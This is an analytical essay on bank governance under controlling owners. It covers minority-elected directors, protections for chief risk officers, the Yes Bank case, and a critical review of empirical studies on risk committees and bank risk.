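One remedy is to let the other shareholders choose some of the directors, as Italy does through list voting. Shareholders with a large enough stake can put forward their own list of candidates, and the law caps the required stake at 2.5 percent of the shares. Most seats go to the list with the most votes, but at least one goes to the most popular minority list, provided that list has no links to the winning one. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2013 study that found minority lists in 40 percent of Italian board elections.

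Cumulative voting is another way to give minority shareholders seats. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can concentrate those votes on a few candidates. With ten seats at the family bank, the outside shareholders could elect four directors with their 40 percent if they all coordinated. Bebchuk and Hamdani like this method less because a single large shareholder could seat a director whom most of the minority opposes, and because it can be hard to tell afterwards which directors the minority elected.

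They prefer a separate vote open only to shareholders unconnected to the owner. This vote can apply to a director's first election, re-election or early removal, and the rules they compare differ at each stage. The table shows who prevails when an owner with a majority of the votes disagrees with most of the other shareholders.

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom, 2014 listing rules | Israel |
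|---|---|---|---|
| First election | Owner | Owner, after at least 90 days | Neither; both must agree |
| Re-election | Owner | Owner, after at least 90 days | Other shareholders |
| Early removal | Owner | Owner | Neither; both must agree |

The British rules required both groups to approve an independent director, but if they disagreed, the company could hold a second vote 90 to 120 days later that needed only an ordinary majority. A determined owner therefore faced a delay and some embarrassment. Israel's system is much stronger because an external director who has upset the owner can win further three-year terms without the owner's votes, up to a total of nine years. Bebchuk and Hamdani both advised on Israel's reforms, so they are not neutral about the approach, although they acknowledge its limits.

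Their own proposal is close to the Israeli model. A controlled company would have at least two such directors, but they would always be a minority of the board. The owner and the other shareholders would both have to approve a director's first appointment, which should keep out unqualified candidates. After that, the other shareholders alone would decide whether the director stays. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built on the idea in a broader framework for dealing with controlling shareholders.

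One objection is that small shareholders may not bother to vote. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research which found that institutional investors in Israel did not vote on directors even when the law gave them a veto, but they argue that a seldom-used right can still deter an owner from the worst abuses. Another objection is that a large minority shareholder could use a seat to extract favours from the owner. That shareholder's candidate would first have to win over most of the other outside shareholders, who would also lose if the director disrupted good projects.

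A more serious difficulty for banks is that the proposal covers conflicts of interest rather than risk. Bebchuk and Hamdani want these directors to have a decisive say only where the owner's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, mainly in deals between the company and the owner, and would leave business strategy to the owner. *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* (2018), a reply to their article, likewise describes vetting such conflicts as the main task of independent directors in controlled companies. A loan to one of the family's own firms would need these directors' approval, but the loan to the unrelated developer would not.

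Outside shareholders might not object to the developer's loan even if they could. Like the family, they gain in proportion to their stake when a bank shifts risk onto its insurer. They may also spread their money over many companies, which would make them more comfortable with the risk than the family is, so a director who served them faithfully might push for more of it.

### What happened at European banks with minority directors

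Barry, Lepetit and colleagues (2022) tested this worry in *Implications for bank risk when directors are related to minority shareholders*. They studied listed banks in 16 western European countries between 2003 and 2017, with 103 banks in the final year. They counted any shareholder with more than 5 percent as controlling, which is a low bar, but the largest shareholder held about 41 percent on average, and a 10 percent threshold led to the same conclusions.

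A director counted as a minority director if he or she was one of the bank's minority shareholders, worked or had worked for one, or shared an uncommon surname with one. About two-thirds of the banks had at least one minority director, and at those banks minority directors held an average of 23 percent of the seats. In Spain, where minority shareholders have been able to appoint directors in proportion to their stakes since 2000, the figure was 44 percent.

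Banks where minority directors had a larger presence were safer by two measures. Their share prices were less volatile, and they had a greater distance to default, a measure similar to the z-score but based on share prices. Their share of bad loans and the riskiness of their assets under the capital rules were no different. The two favourable measures both depend on the stock market, so they are not really independent evidence. They could partly reflect investors' confidence that the owner will treat them fairly, and the banks with minority directors did have higher market valuations. For a supervisor worried about property loans, the finding that bad loans did not differ is more relevant.

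The lower market risk also depended on who the directors were and where the bank was:

- It appeared only where at least one minority director later gained a board seat at another company. Barry and colleagues take this as a sign that the director cared about a reputation for sound judgement.
- It appeared where at least three-quarters of the minority directors had worked in finance or accounting, and not where fewer had.
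- Among banks whose minority directors met either condition, it appeared only in countries with weaker legal protection for shareholders.

The first condition is hard to interpret because directors of a bank that has done well probably receive more offers, so the new seat could be a result of the bank's safety rather than a sign of what caused it. The second condition makes more sense as a cause, since a director has to understand a risk to object to it. This condition would also be easy to write into a rule. The third suggests that minority directors partly make up for weak law, so the result may not hold in countries with strong protection.

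Barry and colleagues tried to deal with reverse causation by matching similar banks with and without minority directors, and by using each bank's past data to predict its present board. These methods help, but they cannot rule out that safer banks attract minority directors. The researchers also could not find out who had nominated each minority director. The controlling owner may have chosen some of them, so the study does not test what Bebchuk and Hamdani propose. It is fairly good evidence that minority directors do not make banks riskier, and weaker evidence that they make banks safer. The share of independent directors, by contrast, had no significant association with any of the four risk measures.

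Three other directors can outvote two minority directors on a five-member risk committee. Even if the minority directors persuade a colleague and win, the committee only advises the board, where the owner's directors have a majority. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept this objection and argue that minority directors cannot protect investors without the power to block deals with the owner. Extending that veto to breaches of the bank's risk limits would cover the developer's loan, but it would also give a few directors control over part of the bank's business, which their proposal tries to avoid.

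The European results offer some evidence that minority directors can be effective without formal power. Their presence was associated with lower market risk even at banks where the controlling shareholders held at least half the shares, and it made no difference whether they chaired the board or sat on the audit committee. They may have influenced decisions by asking awkward questions before the vote, or by making the majority reluctant to overrule an objection recorded in the minutes. Barry and colleagues had data on who the directors were but not on what they did in meetings, so they could not test either explanation.

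## The chief risk officer under a dominant founder

A risk committee meets a few times a year and learns about the bank's loans mainly from the chief risk officer. The committee is of little use unless the officer can bring it bad news without losing the job. That is hardest at a bank whose founder is chief executive and also decides who sits on the board.

Suppose the head of the family in the earlier example runs the bank herself. The officer who objected to the developer's $180 million loan now works for her and has to decide whether to take the objection to a committee she appointed.

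### Hiring, reporting, pay and dismissal

The table compares the Basel guidance with three other texts. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) bind American bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises India's banks, issued its *Risk Management Systems* (2017) to most of the country's commercial banks. In June 2026 the RBI published a stricter draft, *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks - Governance) Second Amendment Directions* (2026), which it proposed to bring into force in January 2027.

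| | Basel Committee | Federal Reserve | RBI, 2017 | RBI draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board or risk committee approves | Officer must have relevant experience | Board approves, for a fixed term | Board approves, normally for at least three years |
| Reports to | Board or risk committee | Risk committee and chief executive | Risk committee or chief executive | Board or its committee; chief executive for administration |
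| Meetings without the chief executive | Officer should be able to have them | No rule | Quarterly, if the officer reports to the chief executive | Quarterly |
| Pay | Board or committee approves | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | No business targets | No link to a business line's results; board or committee reviews performance |
| Early dismissal | Board or committee approves; bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | No rule | Board approves; bank tells the RBI and, if listed, the stock exchange | Board approves; bank gives the RBI the reasons within five working days |

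European Union law also forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

Most of these protections work through the board, so they weaken when the chief executive chose the board. At the family bank, a private meeting between the chief risk officer and the committee is still worth having, because a director with no ties to the founder may hear something the founder would have preferred to keep quiet. But that director can do little with the information if the rest of the board is loyal to the founder.

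Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal fails in the same way. A fixed term probably helps more, because a founder who cuts it short has to do so openly. But she can wait for the term to end, as she can with a director, and an officer who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy her during the first.

A founder can also put pressure on the risk officer less visibly, through pay. The Federal Reserve states what the officer's pay should achieve but not who should set it. The Indian draft gives the final review of the officer's performance to the board or its committee. This would stop a chief executive from marking down an officer for being difficult, but directors who share the founder's opinion of the officer could still do so.

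Notice to the supervisor is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on the founder's directors. It gives the supervisor a reason to ask questions and perhaps to interview the departing officer. The 2026 draft improves on the 2017 circular by covering any exit before the end of the term, so a bank would have to explain a resignation as well as a dismissal. But the bank writes the explanation itself, and neither Indian text requires it to contact the RBI before acting.

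Under the draft, a bank would have to give the RBI at least five working days' notice before its head of compliance or head of internal audit left early. The country's most systemically important banks would also need the RBI's approval to appoint a head of compliance. The RBI proposes neither safeguard for the chief risk officer. Advance notice would be most valuable at a founder's bank, where nobody inside can stop the founder from dismissing the risk officer.

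### Objecting, voting and blocking a loan

None of these texts gives every risk officer the right to stop a loan. The 2017 Indian circular required banks to decide whether the officer was an adviser or a decision-maker. If a committee approved large loans and the officer was one of its decision-makers, the officer had one vote among several, and each member was individually liable for every aspect of the loan, including its risk.

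Under the 2026 draft, the chief risk officer would no longer vote on the credit committee but would attend as an adviser and give reasons for any advice. If the committee wanted to go ahead against that advice without adequate steps to reduce the risk, the decision would pass to the next level of authority. The bank would report every such case to the board or the risk committee. Only the board could overrule the officer without referring the decision to a higher level.

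This should work well at a widely held bank, since it takes the decision away from managers who may have a bonus or a friendship at stake. At the family bank, it would move the developer's loan closer to the founder, who wants to make it. It would still put the objection on record, so the directors would know about it and the RBI's inspectors could later read the officer's advice and see who overruled it.

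Giving the chief risk officer a veto over loans might not change the outcome on its own, because a dominant founder who cannot overrule the officer can look for a new one who agrees with her. A rule would do little at such a bank unless it gave the officer both a veto and protection against dismissal.

### The Risk Management Index

The main evidence that the officer's standing matters comes from Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, all among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. From annual filings for 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts about each company in each year:

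- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job, for the whole group
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the risk committee had worked in banking or finance
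- whether the risk committee met more often that year than the average for all the companies

They combined the six into a single score, the Risk Management Index. They did not have to judge which of the six mattered most, because they used a statistical method that sets the weights according to how the six vary together.

Some of the measurements are rough. Companies disclose pay only for their top five executives, so where the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth. They also counted a chief lending officer as a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole group, although the Basel guidance says a risk officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue. Even by this loose definition, only 40 percent of the companies had a risk officer in 1994. By 2006 about 96 percent did, so whether a bank had one explains almost nothing about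 how well it did in the crisis. The officer's rank and pay and the quality of the committee had to account for the differences.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company's average index score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008. Their main measure, tail risk, is the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent from 1995 to 2010. In the crisis years, companies that scored one standard deviation higher had about 11 percent less tail risk. Their bad loans were also lower by about half a percent of assets, or 1.9 percent of assets for each full point on the index.

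Wells Fargo scored 1.27 before the crisis and Citigroup 0.48. If the two had been otherwise alike, these estimates imply that Wells Fargo's average loss on the worst days would have been 2.3 percentage points smaller than Citigroup's, and its bad loans lower by 1.5 percent of assets. These differences are large, but the researchers advise caution about the size of the crisis estimates. Companies with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that result disappeared once the researchers allowed more fully for company size.

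It is harder to tell whether strong risk officers made banks safer or cautious banks chose strong risk officers. The study has some evidence for the second explanation. Companies that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores than others over the next decade, and their scores did not rise by more. If banks simply adjusted their controls to their risks, one would expect these companies to have learned from the crisis. The researchers interpret this as a sign of fairly rigid attitudes to risk.

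To get around the problem, they compared each company only with itself in other years, and a higher score still went with lower tail risk the following year. They also predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that a competitor's reforms do not directly affect a bank's own risks. This made the estimated effect in the crisis larger than their earlier estimate but much less precise. They conclude that both explanations probably play a part, which seems right.

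Ellul and Yerramilli also replaced the index with two measures, one for the officer's relative pay and one for the committee's experience and frequency of meetings. The lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to the committee measure. The officer's relative pay was linked to higher profits. When they compared each company only with itself over the longer period, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk. The index is therefore better evidence for the officer and the committee together than for a powerful officer alone.

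### Why the result may not carry over to a founder's bank

Ellul and Yerramilli's study has no variable for a controlling owner. Most of the large companies in it were probably widely held, like the large American banks that Caprio and colleagues examined. The study also describes a danger typical of such banks, in which executives and traders with generous bonuses take risks that pay off in most years. In its account, a strong risk officer restrains them, which is possible because the directors have some independence from the executives. A founder who chose the directors could overrule the same officer, with the same rank and pay.

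A dominant founder could get her bank a high score on all six components by giving the risk officer a senior title and a large salary, and putting a retired banker on a committee that meets every month. None of the components records who can dismiss the officer or how often the board has overruled one. The researchers acknowledge that some banks may appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors, while others hold the real power. They treat this as the main alternative to their own hypothesis. Their results count against it for large American banks in general, but it could still be true of the minority with a dominant founder.

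BOK Financial, George Kaiser's bank, is one of the 72. Its score before the crisis was 0.49, against an average of about 0.67. This fits Dupire and Slagmulder's finding that institutions with large owners are less likely to have risk committees and risk officers. But BOK was also smaller than many of the others, and larger companies tend to score higher. Despite its low score, BOK survived the crisis and has since grown from $21 billion in assets to $52 billion.

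The study's closest evidence on founders is its data on how long chief executives had served. Each additional year was associated with a score 0.01 lower. A company whose chief executive had served for 15 years would therefore score on average 0.1 lower than one whose chief executive had served for five, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Most of these chief executives were presumably not founders, and the estimate comes only from the larger companies. Still, it suggests that risk officers have less standing under chief executives who have become hard to remove, and a founder with voting control is even harder to remove.

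If a bank's general attitude to risk explains part of the result, the problem is worse at a founder's bank, where that attitude may largely be the founder's own. A cautious founder would hire a strong risk officer and also make safe loans, and the index would pick up both. Forcing a reckless founder to hire the same officer might not change the loans.

However, a founder who dislikes a risk can back the officer against the traders more firmly than a divided board would, and López-Puertas Lamy's evidence on pay suggests that large owners do restrain their managers. The officer may therefore be unusually effective against risks the founder dislikes but nearly powerless against those she wants. Risk officers can also fail to restrain managers at companies without a dominant founder. Ellul and Yerramilli cite David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned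 senior managers about risky home loans before the crisis but could not restrain them.

### Yes Bank under Rana Kapoor

Rana Kapoor and Ashok Kapur founded the Indian lender Yes Bank in the early 2000s, with Kapoor as chief executive and Kapur as chairman. Gunmen killed Kapur in the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Kapoor ran the bank until early 2019. Kapoor did not own a majority of the shares, so he lacked the outright control that the family in the example has. His influence seems to have come from his position as chief executive and from the founders' right to recommend directors.

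In 2015 the Bombay High Court ruled that Yes Bank's founders had to exercise their right over board appointments jointly, according to Business Standard's *Madhu Kapur gets say on YES Bank board appointments*. The court declared two directors' appointments invalid and questioned the appointment of two others as independent directors. The RBI's 2017 circular made the boards of Indian banks, including Yes Bank's, responsible for approving any early removal of a risk officer.

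The bank's lending rose from 755 billion rupees in the 2015 financial year to 2.41 trillion in 2019, or about 34 percent a year, ThePrint reports. By then 66 percent of it was corporate lending, and several of the largest borrowers, including the housing lender DHFL and the airline Jet Airways, got into difficulty. The growth was visible in the bank's accounts, so the risk committee almost certainly knew about it.

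It is harder to establish how much the committee knew about individual borrowers. According to Euromoney's *India*, the RBI found that Yes Bank had under-reported its bad loans for both the 2016 and 2017 financial years. The committee either received the same understated figures as the public or had better ones and knew that the published figures were wrong. In either case, once the RBI had reported its findings to the bank, the directors had official warning that the bank's classification of loans was unreliable.

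In September 2018, well before it took over the bank, the RBI refused to let Kapoor continue as chief executive beyond January 2019. Ravneet Gill, who had run Deutsche Bank in India, replaced him in March 2019, and Kapoor sold the last of his shares that November. On 5 March 2020 the RBI announced a moratorium, a temporary freeze on the bank's payments, in *Yes Bank Ltd. placed under Moratorium* (2020). It also took control from the board and appointed Prashant Kumar, a former finance chief of the State Bank of India, as administrator. The circular on risk officers was then almost three years old, and Kapoor had run the bank for the first 21 months after it was issued.

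The court ruling of 2015 and the RBI's findings are official decisions. The most serious claims about particular loans are allegations by the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative agency:

- The CBI alleges that a group executive vice president conspired with others to approve a loan of 7.5 billion rupees to a company controlled by DHFL's directors, and ignored objections to it. The Free Press Journal reported this in an account of a court's refusal to grant the executive bail.
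- The CBI also alleges that Kapoor made fraudulent loans in 2017 to companies in the Anil Dhirubhai Ambani Group. It puts Yes Bank's loss at 27.97 billion rupees, or about $317 million, according to Risk.net's *Op risk data*. The CBI has obtained official permission to prosecute Kapoor in a case about two of the group's companies, as Outlook Business' *CBI Gets Sanction To Prosecute Rana Kapoor In Fraud Case* reported when the court had yet to decide whether to take up the charges.

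Of the two, the bail order reveals more about how the bank handled objections, but the Free Press Journal does not say who objected to the DHFL loan, whether the chief risk officer was involved or whether the risk committee heard about it. Someone in the credit department could have raised the objections, and a manager could have dismissed them before they reached a director. A bail order also decides only whether a defendant should await trial in custody, so the judge's harsh words about the executive do not establish guilt.

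The executive argued that he was a junior member of the team, carrying out a committee's decision on instructions from his superiors, including Kapoor. The judge replied that an employee was responsible for protecting the bank's interest, even when the co-accused insisted otherwise. That is a reasonable standard for judging a crime, but it is hard to meet for someone whose career depends on the founder. If the executive's account is accurate, a formal way to raise objections without going through Kapoor could have helped both him and the bank.

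The 2026 draft might have provided part of such a route. If the chief risk officer had advised against the DHFL loan, the decision would have moved up a level and the bank would have had to report the case to the board or the risk committee. Directors without ties to Kapoor would then have had a chance to ask about it. They might still have approved the loan. The draft would not have applied if the risk officer had agreed to the loan and the objections had come from somebody else.

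Yes Bank is also a biased guide to how often founders overrule risk officers. Prosecutors and journalists trace loans that went bad, but a loan that a founder dropped on the risk officer's advice leaves no loss to investigate. Banks do not have to publish such cases, so there would be little public record even of a founder who regularly gave way. The RBI's proposed reports would let supervisors count the loans that each bank made against its risk officer's advice. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the officer might have won every argument or stopped objecting.

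## Studies of risk committees and risk officers by type of owner

Comparisons of many banks are a better guide to what risk committees and risk officers usually achieve than a single case like Yes Bank. The most careful comparisons use an American law that forced some banks to create a risk committee, but they do not compare types of owner. Studies from Asia, the Gulf and Africa provide somewhat more evidence about owners, but their methods are weaker and their results conflict.

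### When the law forced banks to have a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some of these banks already complied when the Act became law, and the rest had until 2015 to do so. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

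Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), used this difference to look for a causal effect. They describe the design in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Their first test compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or an officer with the change at banks that already had one. Both groups faced the Act's many other requirements, so their effects should largely cancel out. The second test compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, using only banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets. Too few banks were close to $50 billion for a similar test of the risk officer.

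The data ran from 2005 to 2018, and the measures of risk included share price volatility, losses on the worst trading days and bad loans. Of 120 estimates, 3 percent showed significantly lower risk after a bank added a committee or an officer, 14 percent showed significantly higher risk, and 83 percent showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that the requirements had no causal effect on risk.

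Of the 120 estimates, about four were statistically significant in favour of the law and about 17 were significant against it. If the law had no effect, the usual 5 percent standard would still produce about three significant results in each direction, so the four favourable ones are no evidence of a benefit. Seventeen is more than chance would suggest, but the estimates reuse the same banks in different combinations, so the 17 are far from being separate findings of harm.

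*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the 2010 Act, but no sign that the committee or the officer caused this. The Act's other requirements are an obvious alternative explanation. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a university summary of the research, reports that banks paid more attention to risk in these years for reasons unrelated to the two mandates.

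The result is more certain for risk committees than for risk officers. By 2006 nearly all the large American banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a risk officer, loosely defined, so the law could have forced few of them to create the post. The threshold test applies only to medium-sized banks, and a bank with $2 trillion in assets and a large derivatives business might benefit more from a committee than one with $12 billion in assets.

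### When banks chose a committee themselves

Many American banks set up a risk committee before anyone required it. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues followed listed banks from 2003 to 2018. The share with a risk committee rose from 5 percent to 71 percent over that period. More than half of the banks with less than $10 billion in assets had one by 2018, even though the law exempted them.

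In 2006, before the crisis and the law, the banks most likely to have a risk committee were large and complex and had relatively little capital. This fits the researchers' account of what a risk committee is for. A simple lender's board can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives relies on forward-looking estimates of risk that accounting rules don't standardise, so someone on the board has to make sure those estimates are sound.

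This account gives no reason to expect a committee to reduce risk, since a board that trusts its risk figures may decide that the bank can bear more. Stulz and colleagues therefore also looked at the Sharpe ratio, which is the return on a bank's shares above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that return. A committee that stops a bank from taking risks for too little reward should raise this ratio, whether or not it lowers risk.

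They first tested whether having a risk committee had helped banks in the crisis. Of the 61 banks in their sample that already had more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008 those 24 did not have less volatile share prices, smaller losses on the worst days or fewer bad loans than the others, and their return on assets was lower. The crisis result for the Risk Management Index was more favourable, but that index measured the officer's rank and the committee's experience and activity, while this test measured only whether a committee existed.

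They then compared each bank before and after it created a committee, treating committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law. Neither risk nor performance changed significantly at banks that created a committee because of the law, which agrees with Balasubramanyan and colleagues.

After a bank voluntarily created a risk committee, its share price fell less on its worst days but was more volatile overall, and its return on equity and share returns were lower. Smaller falls on the worst days could accompany higher volatility if, for instance, a bank took more everyday risk while avoiding the kind that could ruin it. One of these two results may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested eight outcomes for each kind of committee.

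The members' expertise mattered more than the existence of the committee. The researchers counted a member as an expert if he or she had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a master's degree in business or finance. At banks with voluntary committees, an increase in experts from none to half the members was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25 percent of assets, a large change given that bad loans averaged only 0.5 percent of assets at banks with a committee in 2006. It was also associated with a higher Sharpe ratio. At banks that had formed committees because of the law, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits.

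A board that recruits experts before it has to probably cares about risk in other ways too, and might have cut its bad loans without a committee, so these results don't show that voluntary committees work and compulsory ones don't. Some banks that acted in 2010 or later may also have wanted a committee anyway, and each could choose its own date before the deadline. The Sharpe ratio measures performance for shareholders and ignores what the deposit insurer loses when a bank fails, so it could rise with the kind of risk-shifting that the owner in the earlier example would choose.

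A voluntary risk committee also means something different at a bank with a controlling owner, because the owner's board can abolish it as well as replace its members. A legal requirement to have a committee prevents only its abolition. The closest evidence in the American study concerns powerful chief executives. Banks were less likely to have a risk committee in 2006 if more of their directors had joined after the chief executive took office. At a bank run by its founder, that could be every director. This association appeared in only one version of the test, and Stulz and colleagues call the evidence limited.

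### What committee chairs told researchers

Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks, to find out whether banks that had never wanted a committee complied with the law by creating one that did nothing. All 18 who said whom they mainly dealt with named the chief risk officer, and none described a chief executive who obstructed this contact. Even chairs whose boards had created the committee because of the law did not want to return its work to the audit committee.

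The chairs also said their committees spent just over half their meeting time on regulatory matters. Their average rating of how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy was 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

The researchers conclude that these committees are not rubber stamps. The regular contact with risk officers supports this conclusion, as does American supervisors' practice of reading committee minutes, which makes it harder for a committee to do nothing. But the chairs were describing their own work, and they came from 19 of the 203 financial companies that the researchers had identified as having such a committee. The low score for disagreement could mean either that managers bring sensible policies to the committee or that members rarely press an objection. The committee at the family bank that approved the developer's loan could truthfully give the same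 answers, since its chair might speak to the risk officer every week and almost never disagree with the family.

### State and private banks in Asia

In *Risk governance and bank risk-taking behavior*, Abid, Gull and colleagues (2021) compared 68 state-owned and 117 private listed commercial banks in 12 Asian countries, from Turkey to Japan, between 2010 and 2017. They recorded whether each bank had a risk committee, how large it was and how often it met. They also recorded whether the bank had a chief risk officer and whether that officer was independent, by which they mean reporting directly to the board.

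They measured four kinds of risk. Credit risk was the money set aside for loan losses as a share of loans, and liquidity risk was loans divided by deposits. Insolvency risk was based on the z-score, and operational risk was the volatility of the return on assets. The table shows which risks were significantly lower at banks with more of each feature. No feature was associated with significantly higher risk in either group.

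| Feature | State-owned banks | Private banks |
|---|---|---|
| Has a risk committee | Liquidity | Liquidity, operational |
| Larger committee | Credit | All four |
| More committee meetings | Credit (weak) | Credit, liquidity |
| Has a chief risk officer | Credit | Liquidity, operational |
| Officer reports directly to the board | Credit | Credit, liquidity, operational |

Abid and colleagues conclude that risk governance works at private banks but is largely symbolic at state-owned ones, where politics drives lending. The number of significant results supports this conclusion, with 13 of a possible 20 at private banks and five at state banks, but the coefficients support it much less.

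Among both state and private banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had lower credit risk. Their loan-loss provisions were lower by 2.4 percent of loans at state banks and 5.1 percent at private ones. These differences are similar relative to average provisions, which were 3.3 percent of loans at state banks and 6.1 percent at private ones. Judging by the precision of the two estimates, chance could also easily explain the gap between them. Simply having a risk officer was associated with lower credit risk at state banks but not at private ones, the reverse of the headline finding. The association between having a risk committee and liquidity risk was much larger at state banks than at private ones.

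Part of the apparent contrast may reflect the smaller number of state banks, because an association of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant with fewer observations. The researchers do not report a test of the difference between the two groups' coefficients, which they would need to show that risk governance works better at private banks.

The researchers also ran a second analysis, which accounted for each bank's risk in the previous year and used past values of the governance features to address reverse causation. Here, having a risk officer who reported directly to the board was associated with lower risk on all four measures, at both state and private banks. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that risk officers at state banks are merely symbolic.

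Some of the numbers in the first analysis cannot be right as printed. One coefficient implies that having a chief risk officer raises a private bank's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets, by 16.8, but the highest value for any bank in the sample was 2.1. The increase in the second analysis is 0.04, which is much more believable. The first analysis also has implausibly large coefficients for liquidity and operational risk at private banks, which account for several entries in the table. The results for credit risk are more reasonable in size, though a few banks with very large provisions affect the averages.

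The study would provide little evidence about family-controlled banks even if its figures were perfect. "Private" covers every bank that the researchers did not class as state-owned, so it combines banks that one family controls with widely held ones. The five largest shareholders held 55 percent of the average private bank, which suggests that many had a controlling owner, but five unrelated funds with 11 percent each would produce the same figure. If risk officers restrained managers at the widely held banks and had no influence at the family-controlled ones, the average result for private banks could still be favourable. The researchers adjusted for each bank's ownership concentration but did not report whether risk officers had less effect where concentration was high.

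### A closer look at state-owned banks

In *Banks' Risk-taking and State Ownership*, Lee and Hooy (2020) draw a more optimistic conclusion about boards at state banks. They studied 224 banks in nine Asian emerging markets from 2009 to 2017, and counted a bank as state-owned if the state held at least 30 percent. The state-owned banks were riskier on most measures. Their share of bad loans was 0.9 percentage points higher than at other banks, and the average across all banks was 3.5 percent. They also had more volatile return on equity and fewer liquid assets, but their capital was no different.

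The researchers then asked whether this extra risk was smaller where the board had a stronger corporate governance committee, which makes sure that directors follow the company's standards. This committee is separate from a risk committee but shares some of its monitoring work. At state banks, having a larger share of the board on the committee went with steadier returns and, less certainly, more liquid assets. The association with returns was small, with a share 30 percentage points higher going with volatility about 0.16 points lower, from an average of 3.15. The committee's share of the board had no effect on bad loans, where lending for political reasons would be most likely to show up.

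At banks without a large state stake, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of independent directors was associated with a decrease of 0.2 points in the share of bad loans. At state banks, it was associated with no decrease and, if anything, a slight increase. Lee and Hooy suggest that governments use these banks to finance job-creating projects that private lenders would refuse. They still maintain that independent directors reduce risk at state banks, citing the banks' greater liquidity. But their evidence on bad loans suggests that independent directors lose their influence when the owner wants the loans made.

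However, the data on boards cover well under half of the observations. The average share of women directors in them is 45 percent, which seems far too high for Asian banks in those years. If that figure is wrong, the figures for committees and independent directors may be wrong too.

### More risk with more controls in the Gulf and Africa

Two other studies found that stronger risk governance can go with more risk. Srairi (2026) studied 58 banks in the Gulf and found more risk where a bank's risk governance scored higher. The coefficients in the paper's text differ from those in one of its tables, so the size of the association is unclear. The five largest owners held 78 percent of the average bank, so few of these banks can have been widely held. The sample is therefore useful for describing risk governance under powerful owners but poorly suited to comparing banks with and without such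 owners.

Mashamba and Gani (2022), in *Risk governance and risk-taking behavior of banks in emerging markets*, reported a similar result for 41 listed banks in 12 African countries. In their main analysis, banks with a separate risk committee took more risk, as did banks whose chief risk officer sat on the board. They measured risk as the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets. Under the capital rules, a business loan has a higher risk weight than a government bond.

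The committee result varies with how the analysis is set up. When the researchers added three combinations of other governance features to the analysis, the coefficient for having a committee changed from 1.18 to -0.88, and both figures were statistically significant. The coefficient was not significant in two simpler versions. It was positive in three further checks, and in one of them it was more than three times as large as in the main analysis. Since 87 percent of the observations came from banks with a committee, the estimate depends on comparisons with a small number of banks without one. The result for a risk officer on the board was positive in almost every version, so it deserves a little more weight.

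Mashamba and Gani planned to measure whether each bank had an owner with at least 10 percent and whether the state was such an owner, but they only had the data to separate foreign from domestic banks. The study therefore offers no evidence about controlling owners. Its result on foreign ownership is also confusing, because the positive coefficient means by their definition that foreign-owned banks took more risk, but they interpret it as showing that domestic banks did.

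They suggest that the main result arises because good governance makes managers serve shareholders better, and shareholders want more risk. This explanation also fits what Otero and colleagues found in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that risky banks need more controls. Suppose that a risk committee always reduces bad loans by 1 percentage point. Banks where 6 percent of loans would otherwise go bad create a committee, and banks where 3 percent would go bad do not. A researcher would then find 5 percent bad loans at banks with a committee and 3 percent at the others, and might conclude that committees add 2 points of bad loans when they actually remove 1. Stulz and colleagues found that American banks with less capital were more likely to have a committee, so the example is plausible. The bias can also make controls look more effective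 than they are, if cautious owners both lend safely and hire strong risk officers.

The Asian and African studies try to correct for this by using each bank's earlier governance to predict its later governance. That helps if past governance affects today's risk only through today's governance. But the owner who chose the committee five years ago is often the same owner who decides on loans now, so the correction does not remove the owner's influence. Governance features also vary little over time, as Abid and colleagues acknowledge, so there is little change to analyze.

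Like the Risk Management Index, these studies count structures, not how often the board overrules the risk officer. This distorts comparisons between types of owner, because the same structure gives the officer different amounts of power. The scores are therefore least informative for banks with the strongest owners. At a widely held bank, an officer who reports to the board reports to people the chief executive may not control, while at a family bank those people may be the founder's relatives.

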